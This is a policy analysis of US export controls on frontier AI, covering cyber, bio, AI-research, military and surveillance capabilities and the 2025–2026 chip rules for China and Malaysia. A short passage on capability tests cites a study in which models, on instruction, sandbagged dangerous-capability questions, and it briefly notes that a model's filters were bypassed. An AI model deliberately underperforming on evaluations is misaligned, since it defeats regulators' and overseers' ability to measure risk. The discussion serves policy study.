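Mythos Preview's lead over the trend implies that a typical frontier model would match it around November 2026. If Chinese developers stay eight months behind, they would match it around July 2027. By this rough estimate, keeping Mythos Preview from China would have delayed China's access to a comparable model by about 15 months, counting from the April release. About eight of those months had passed by early December 2026.

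A developer that hosts its model can enforce a restriction moderately well, although Amazon's researchers got past Fable's filters and Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

The strongest argument against a broad control is that it would harm legitimate users. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with the new Anthropic and OpenAI models, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Many defenders are foreign. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, is Swedish, and a rule barring access by all foreign persons would cut him off from a tool for securing code that runs on millions of American machines.

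Wide access helps attackers too. They may need only one flaw, while defenders have to find it, fix it and persuade everyone to install the fix. Anthropic therefore argued for giving defenders a head start before similar models become widely available. This is a sensible compromise, but it favors large companies that the developer already knows over a volunteer who maintains an important program alone.

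The case for control is much stronger for exploit development than for finding flaws, because the new models add less to finding flaws and restricting that capability would hurt defenders more.

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons rank first in severity because an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people. Chemical weapons are also deadly, but they don't spread from person to person. Past attempts suggest that expertise is a real obstacle for both. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

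Whether AI removes this obstacle is disputed, partly because models look much more helpful on written tests than in a laboratory. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which small groups of people spent up to two days writing plans to acquire a biological weapon. Graders gave the plans an average of 25% when people had only the internet and 63% when they also had the model without its safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its protections because it couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help.

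In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a larger experiment in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 beginners to work on biology tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the results are also consistent with a modest benefit.

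Skeptics take this as evidence that hands-on skill matters more than information. Others reply that the trial tested beginners using models now more than a year old, and that a trained biologist might gain more. Both points are reasonable. The trial is the best evidence that 2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show what today's much stronger models would do.

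OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone deliberately retrained it for biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that the retrained model did only slightly better than existing open models, several of them Chinese. A US license requirement set at that level of ability would have withheld very little, because models nearly as capable were already available abroad.

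Export controls are also a rather poor fit for this danger. Governments that want biological weapons can employ their own scientists, so small groups and individuals would gain most from a model's help. Some of them are Americans, whom export licensing doesn't affect. A filter that blocks dangerous requests from all users covers them. BIS already requires licenses to export many pathogens and some of the equipment for growing them.

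A narrow restriction would at least hinder little legitimate work. Few customers need the most sensitive information, and a developer could verify the vaccine researchers who do. A filter that also refused ordinary questions from biology students would hinder much more.

### Automated AI research

A country with an AI system that does AI research might be able to improve its other abilities, including hacking and weapons design, faster than its rivals could respond. If so, AI research is the most important capability on the list, even though it harms nobody directly. Experts disagree about whether the improvement would be that fast.

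*RE-Bench*, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering problems. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents because they made better use of the extra time. Agents have since become far better at long tasks and now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

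The argument over severity is largely about computing power, because new ideas need testing, often in large experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. When it is well above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and when it is near 0, they can't.

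One version of their calculation gave 2.58. Another, which took account of the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero. These results have opposite implications. If the first is right, a stolen model that works as a researcher could help China overcome its shortage of chips. If the second is right, the shortage would hold back automated researchers as much as human ones. (Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so the shortage matters to some extent either way.)

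Restricting this ability in a product already on sale would badly hurt legitimate customers. The same agent can speed up an AI training program or a bank's accounting software, and its developer would have trouble telling the two customers apart. The case for control is stronger for the weights of systems that a laboratory uses only internally, because restricting their export takes nothing away from outside customers. But the deemed export rule could then apply to the laboratory's own foreign researchers.

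### Military intelligence, targeting and autonomous weapons

AI already makes armed forces measurably more effective. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that about 20 people using the targeting system of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kateryna Bondar, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2025, reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

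Both cases show large benefits, but neither depended mainly on a frontier language model. The Army spent years connecting its sensors, databases and staff, and an adversary wouldn't get those connections by opening an account with an AI developer. The drones use small programs that run on cheap chips, and Chinese companies can make both the programs and the chips.

China also has many suppliers. Cole McFaul and colleagues, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts with the Chinese military. Many of the winners were universities and fairly young private companies, so a list of traditional arms makers would omit them.

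The case for controlling software designed for targeting or weapons is strong and largely settled. The State Department already licenses its export under the rules for arms, and few civilians want it. A general model that summarizes intelligence reports is much harder to restrict because it does the same work for an insurance company. For such a model, officials can learn more from the customer's identity than from any test of the model.

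The remaining dispute is about how much general models will add to military capability. Processing more information and planning faster might give a military a decisive advantage, but poor data and untrained officers might limit the benefit. There is too little public evidence from real operations to tell which is more likely.

### Mass surveillance

Surveillance rarely causes sudden mass casualties, but it can help a government imprison its opponents and stay in power for decades. People who give human rights a lot of weight in export policy will rate surveillance as more severe than those who focus on attacks against the United States.

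Language models could remove a traditional limit on government surveillance, the need for people to read what is collected. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. The users had asked ChatGPT to help fix the tool's code, but the tool itself appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama.

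That case shows why foreign availability weakens the argument for controlling this capability. A model from 2024 can sort millions of ordinary messages by topic and attitude, so monitoring them doesn't require the best model. Chinese companies also lead in older kinds of surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it in 63 of them and American companies in 32.

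BIS has dealt with surveillance by restricting exports to specific organizations. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organizations, including police bureaus and the camera maker Hikvision, on the Entity List for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. This at least stops American companies from helping particular abusers. A control on the capability itself would cover every program that sorts text or recognizes faces. It would be very expensive and have little effect on governments that can buy from China.

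### Can a test trigger a control?

To base a rule on one of these abilities, regulators need a test that identifies it reliably. Hacking is the easiest to test because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Biological tests have to use substitutes because testing the real thing would be unethical. Performance in military and surveillance uses depends so heavily on the customer's data and equipment that testing the model alone reveals little.

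Even the results of cyber tests are uncertain near a threshold. If a rule covered models at least four months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview's best estimate would put it over the line and GPT-5.5's would not, but each model's 90% range includes four months. A developer with a borderline result could reasonably ask for another test.

Small benchmarks make this worse. CAISI warned that its estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark. If the benchmark's 41 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, a model that succeeded in 20 of them could have a true success rate between about 34% and 64%. A model that failed all 41 could still succeed about 7% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker with many targets.

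Tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview had mostly saturated Anthropic's earlier benchmarks, so the company switched to testing whether the model could find flaws that nobody knew about. The model can't have read the answers to such a test during training. But a regulator can't easily repeat the test, because the flaws become known once the model finds them.

A license requirement would also give developers a reason to want a low score. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and both did so while keeping their scores on general questions. A regulator would need to examine a model closely enough to catch a developer who had lowered its score this way.

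Some lawmakers want to use capability tests anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill that would define the models it covers by their capabilities. Mowshowitz calls this approach tricky but, in theory, great. A capability test is easier to justify for a reporting duty than for an export ban, because a developer it wrongly includes only has to file reports.

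Tests are therefore good enough for deciding which models to examine carefully for cyber abilities, and probably for biological ones, but they aren't precise enough for a single score to trigger a worldwide ban.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The federal government has chosen to define a *covered frontier model* by its cyber ability. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days, until August 1, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and set the threshold. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting several other officials. The order has no equivalent test for biology, AI research or the other candidate capabilities.

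The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports usually say they come before public release. If those partners then have the model for a few weeks before the public does, the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

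The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks pushed for this language and for the 30-day limit, while others in the administration wanted a mandatory system, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

This bar prevents officials from using that section of the order to require licenses, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore send its letter to Anthropic ten days later without violating the order.

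*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then approved a broad release on July 8. No developer has publicly refused such a request, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. But after the shutdown of Fable, refusing would be a large risk, and "de facto licensing" seems a fair description for the largest developers.

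### What the government has built since August

The White House finished the framework around the deadline but decided not to publish it, and showed it to selected companies on August 4. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what counts as either. During the government's review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

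The framework leaves out open-weight models. That is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can't recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants other countries to adopt American open models (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

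It is unclear how far the classified benchmark has progressed. Defense One (2026) reported in September that the NSA was helping to implement the order. In late August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not name the participating companies (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The government hasn't published a list of covered models or trusted partners.

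Another part of the order led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration announced on July 14, where AI companies and the government coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) objects that the government did not disclose which companies participate or the legal authority behind the clearinghouse.

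Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the agencies didn't produce it. Its best argument is that the order classifies only the benchmarking process. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

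### The part played by CAISI

The order doesn't mention CAISI, which seemed the obvious agency to run these tests. CAISI already had agreements with leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards institute it belongs to. The order gives the commerce secretary a consulting role through NIST's director, a phrase the White House added late in drafting, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). While the White House was working on the order, CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

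In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) asks them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. His main example is CAISI's DeepSeek work, which warned American companies about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

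The reported ban can't have been complete at first, since CAISI published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 after the model's release in July. But by November, CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

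CAISI therefore still tests models, but with less independence and no formal power over which models the government designates. When Congress asked in July who had analyzed the risk from Fable, the head of BIS pointed to CAISI. If CAISI's assessments stay private and its staff answer to the White House, outsiders can't tell whether a future export restriction followed from the tests or from a political decision.

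### A threshold that nobody outside can check

There are good reasons to keep the test problems secret. Once a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the score stops measuring ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could also train its model to fail those problems. And if the NSA includes flaws that nobody has fixed yet, publishing the test would help attackers.

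These reasons apply to the problems themselves, but much less to the rest of the process, such as how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use, how the NSA combines the scores and how it treats a borderline result. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the passing grade. A platform NIST announced in July is a partial precedent. It grades AI systems on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

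Under the order, the NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model has passed the threshold, or why. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, wrote on X that a developer can decline the program but can't see or contest the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories are also unhappy. Those that the White House didn't invite in August can't read even the unclassified rules.

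Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. An outside critic could show that Anthropic's 72.4% depended on two bugs only because Anthropic had published the details. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar weakness, only people inside the government, including some who built the test, can find it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already work on classified projects and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The outside checks would add time and cost, but they would give developers an independent review without revealing the test problems. However, the centers depend on the Defense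 Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to contradict the agency.

The NSA also has an interest, because its job includes breaking into foreign networks and early access to a strong hacking model would help it do that. This is a reason to want a second opinion on a model, though it doesn't mean the NSA would misjudge it.

Congress has limited means of overseeing the NSA's tests. The order doesn't require any report to Congress, and its right to request export control files probably doesn't cover the tests. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could ask for a classified briefing, but they couldn't discuss it publicly. An annual classified report listing the models tested, the results and any appeals would help the committees see whether the NSA applied the threshold consistently.

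All this is tolerable while the label leads only to a voluntary review. It would be much less tolerable if BIS began using the label to decide which models need an export license, because a company could then face criminal penalties based on a threshold it had never seen.

### The candidates compared

Exploit development has the strongest case for an export control on a general model, although the case weakens as foreign models catch up. Help with biological weapons has the strongest case for safeguards that apply to every user. The case for controlling automated AI research could become stronger than either, but that depends on an unresolved dispute about computing power. In the table, "strong" means that a test supports control, and "weak" means that it counts against control. A "strong" rating for cost therefore means that legitimate users would lose little.

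| Capability | Severity | What the model adds | Lack of foreign equivalents | Enforceability | Low cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Strong | Medium; experts disagree | Weak to medium | Weak to medium | Weak |
| Developing exploits | Strong | Strong | Medium, and falling; experts disagree on how fast | Medium for hosted models | Medium; experts disagree |
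| Biological and chemical weapons | Very strong | Medium; experts disagree | Weak to medium | Medium for filters, weak for export licenses | Strong if narrow |
| Automated AI research | Possibly very strong; experts disagree | Strong in a well-equipped laboratory | Medium | Medium for internal systems, weak for products on sale | Strong for internal systems, weak for products on sale |
| Military uses | Strong | Strong for dedicated systems; experts disagree on general models | Weak | Strong for dedicated systems, weak for general models | Strong for dedicated systems, weak for general models |
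| Mass surveillance | Medium to strong; experts disagree | Medium | Very weak | Weak, except against named customers | Weak |

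## How do blanket and targeted controls on chips compare?

The same chip can run a hacking model or a bank's accounts, so chip controls have to target a country, a buyer or a use rather than a single dangerous capability. Since January 2025, the US government has tried three designs. The AI Diffusion Rule required export licenses almost everywhere. A January 2026 rule allowed some chip exports to China under conditions, and a November 2026 rule covers data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

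Suppose a Malaysian company plans a data center with 5,000 H200s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The Chinese company would get the computing power without any chips going to China. The data center would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 79 million, including about 15.8 million from the rented chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, sellers needed a license to ship advanced chips to the arms-embargoed countries and to some others that BIS considered risky. Malaysia wasn't one of them. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the requirement to the whole world and treated countries in three ways:

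- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import chips almost freely.
- Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 still faced a presumption of denial.
- Everyone else, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, got a cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s.

Then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to protect the most advanced technology while allowing its "broad diffusion" to partner countries, according to FDD's *‘Safeguard the Most Advanced AI Technology’* (2025).

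Large operators could get around the cap by passing a security review. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of approval. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under the arms embargo could get one for specified locations. BIS also used the worldwide authorization to try to influence where the industry would grow. Companies that held it had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country.

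The Malaysian company would have needed a license or an approval, because the exemption for small orders ended at about 1,700 H200s a year. Its order would have used a tenth of Malaysia's cap. BIS would have learned about the data center before any chips shipped, without having to suspect the buyer first, which is the main advantage of a blanket rule. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, more than the caps for Singapore and Malaysia combined. It could hardly have bought that many under the rule without a security review.

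But the rule didn't prohibit the Malaysian company from renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese customer. BIS had said in older opinions that renting out computing power wasn't an export, though it could have made a ban on such rentals a condition of the license. Smugglers could also have divided a large purchase into orders small enough to be exempt. Anthropic supported the rule but asked the government to lower the threshold for that exemption.

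The burden would have fallen mostly on buyers that nobody suspected. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the favored allies, although goods move freely within the EU. Poland, a NATO member, had the same cap as countries with no American alliance. Microsoft supported the security standards but objected to the caps, and warned in February 2025 that capped countries would turn to China for chips.

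Microsoft's warning was premature, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips for China, let alone for a hundred other countries. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but the ministry withdrew the statement almost at once. The allies had a better complaint, because a country's cap didn't depend on whether any chips had gone missing there.

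No exporter ever had to comply with the caps. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had 120 days after its publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That made the deadline May 15, and Commerce announced on May 13 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies. Commerce only announced that month that it would rescind the rule, although some commentary says it did so then. BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026.

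For those 18 months, a Malaysian-owned company could buy 5,000 H200s without anyone enforcing a license requirement. But according to May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed a license. BIS explains that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the pause in enforcement never covered it. According to Mondaq, the requirement comes from a rule that took effect in November 2023. This supports the view that the unlicensed sales to such subsidiaries were illegal, although BIS waited a year to say so.

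### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China a significant change from the "blanket presumption of denial" since 2022. To get this review, the exporter has to certify a long list of facts, and the dispute over the rule is largely about whether anyone can verify them.

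Some of these conditions are easy to check. The independent laboratory can measure a chip's speed and memory, and BIS can check the 50% cap on exports by comparing Nvidia's sales in the two countries.

A useful side effect of that cap is that a chip designed for the Chinese market, like the H20, gains almost nothing from the lenient policy. Such a chip has few American buyers, so its quota is close to zero. Morgan Lewis adds that, to qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

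The conditions on American supply are much harder to verify. The exporter certifies that making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from "similar node or more advanced" chips for American customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes. Unless the H200s come from existing stock, Nvidia has to show what TSMC would otherwise have made with that capacity, which nobody can measure directly.

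Verification is hardest once the chips are in China. License applicants have to confirm that the chips aren't for military or weapons use and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. But American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and an inspector who finds the chips in place still can't tell what they have been running.

One license condition seems almost impossible to enforce. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise BIS not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would prevent it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. To enforce that, BIS would have to prove which chips Alibaba had used, and the published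 file wouldn't show it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy creates "ambiguity and enforcement challenges" while giving China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have. BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It also estimated that about 100 extra applications a year would take companies 28.3 more hours in total, or 17 minutes each, which is too little time for an exporter to investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers.

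Even a certification that BIS can't fully check can help prosecutors, who often struggle to prove what a seller knew about a buyer. A signed statement gives them something specific to compare with the seller's emails. This helps only against sellers that American courts can reach, and a Chinese buyer that lies to an honest exporter mainly risks losing future shipments.

The 25% tariff on the chips gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that is unrelated to whether the buyer is safe. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for one quarter, on which the tariff would come to as much as $600 million.

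The January rule changed nothing for the Malaysian data center. If the Chinese company had owned the data center, its application for 5,000 H200s would have faced a presumption of denial, while an application to ship the same chips from the United States to Shanghai could get case-by-case review. BIS was stricter about chips in Malaysia, where American agents can often arrange an inspection with the local police, than about chips in China.

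### The November 2026 rule on data centers

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

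One of the rule's two main parts depends on how the chips will be used. A seller needs a license to ship advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Malaysian company rents 15.8 million TPP to its Chinese customer, which is over the limit. The company could avoid the license requirement by renting out 757 H200s instead of 1,000.

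The other part covers five countries where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips going there now need a license even if no Chinese company will use them. So the Malaysian company needs a license for all 5,000 H200s, while an American company building the same data center in Malaysia doesn't, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. But Morrison Foerster's account suggests that this exemption for American companies applies only to the country requirement, so an American operator that rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company would still face the limit on use.

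If the data center is already running, it has 90 days to get a license for its Chinese customer, a deadline that AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) calculates as February 17, 2027. Under the rule, operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because the operator is no longer importing anything. The threat should work on a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it means little to one that is content with its H200s. BIS has a stronger legal basis with new customers, because it treats a change in how a data center uses the chips as a transfer that can need its own license.

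BIS expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The controls depend heavily on these checks, because a seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and a Chinese company that hides behind a Singaporean front looks like an ordinary customer.

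The controls also have a gap inside the United States, where a Chinese company can legally build a data center and use it from abroad, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The November rule applies only to exports and to transfers in other countries, so it doesn't cover chips that go from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia.

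SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them on chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The limit would work well in that case, because it hinders large training runs far more than it hinders running a finished model.

The rule also makes it harder for a foundry to show that an advanced chip it makes for a designer in a riskier country doesn't need a license. Senator Warren had complained in July about a gap in these checks.

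### What the November rule has cost so far

Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers in Malaysia said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stopped. That article appeared on November 13, three days before BIS announced the rule. Lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and the prospect of new controls, so the rule didn't cause the whole freeze.

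Suppliers have been cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total doesn't yet measure lost business, because delayed deals may still go ahead once BIS starts issuing licenses.

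Malaysia's response has been mixed. It wants 117 approved data center projects to comply, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. But the rule exempts American firms from the country requirement and applies it to everyone else. Stan reports that Commerce could impose import restrictions or further licensing rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

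China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### One data center, three rules

| Rule | Buying 5,000 H200s for Malaysia | Renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, as written | License or security approval; uses a tenth of the national cap | Allowed, unless a license condition forbids it |
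| Diffusion Rule unenforced, May 2025 to November 2026 | No license enforced | Allowed |
| January 2026 rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| November 2026 rule | License required, unless the operator is American | License required above 757 chips |

The November rule is the best targeted of the three because it is the only one that restricts the rental itself. It also provides most of the Diffusion Rule's early warning in Malaysia without offending Poland or Switzerland. But it does not apply worldwide. A smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult can try the Philippines, and BIS will have to notice the change and write another rule. The Diffusion Rule left no such gap, except among the 18 allies.

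The January rule has a different purpose and partly works against the other two. The Chinese company in the example may no longer be able to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia, but it can still apply to buy them.

### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to report their location. As of December 8, 2026, it was part of the negotiated defense bill that Congress was expected to pass within days.

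The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature proves that the right chip answered, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai.

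A smuggler can keep the chip offline, but a chip that never responds is also suspicious. If BIS had been receiving regular responses from Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, it might have noticed within weeks that some had stopped responding, though it still wouldn't have known where they were.

Nvidia's main objection to building controls into chips is that hackers could exploit them and foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, which Nvidia denied having. The concern is more serious for a remote off switch than for a location check, and Nvidia developed optional location software later that year. A bigger limitation is that the 1,000 H200s rented to the Chinese company would pass every location check, because they are in Malaysia.

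### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. News reports list three other chip bills that negotiators attached to the defense bill, but not this one.

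The November rule makes the act less urgent but doesn't replace it. BIS currently controls rented computing indirectly, through licenses for the chips. The act would let BIS restrict the service itself, including when a Chinese company uses a data center in Virginia. A clear statute would also be harder to challenge in court than BIS's departure from its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the bill would probably limit AI development in the United States, because cloud companies might lose foreign customers and, with them, some of the money they invest in new data centers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues instead that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Both could be right, since a narrow definition can inconvenience ordinary customers while leaving determined ones a way around it. The effect on American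 companies will depend mostly on the threshold BIS sets. A threshold as high as the November limit would leave nearly all of their customers unaffected.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Any limit on rented computing requires the operator to know who the customer is. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The November rule requires data centers that serve companies in the listed countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells cloud companies to expect more such requirements if the act becomes law, including keeping records of individual transactions.

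Cloud companies object to customer checks because of the cost and because they would have to collect sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. They also warn that foreign customers will move to competitors that ask fewer questions. These objections are weaker for very large rentals. A customer who wants 1,000 H200s negotiates a contract worth millions of dollars, and the operator already has to find out whether that customer can pay. Checks on everyone who rents a single chip would be far more intrusive and would catch very little.

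Identity checks are weakest against front companies, which have real registration papers. Malaysia may help detect these companies. It is considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A local regulator can visit a site or demand bank records much more easily than a cloud company in another country.

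### More enforcement staff

In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the CNAS report on smuggling. Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. The $44 million increase is less than 2% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

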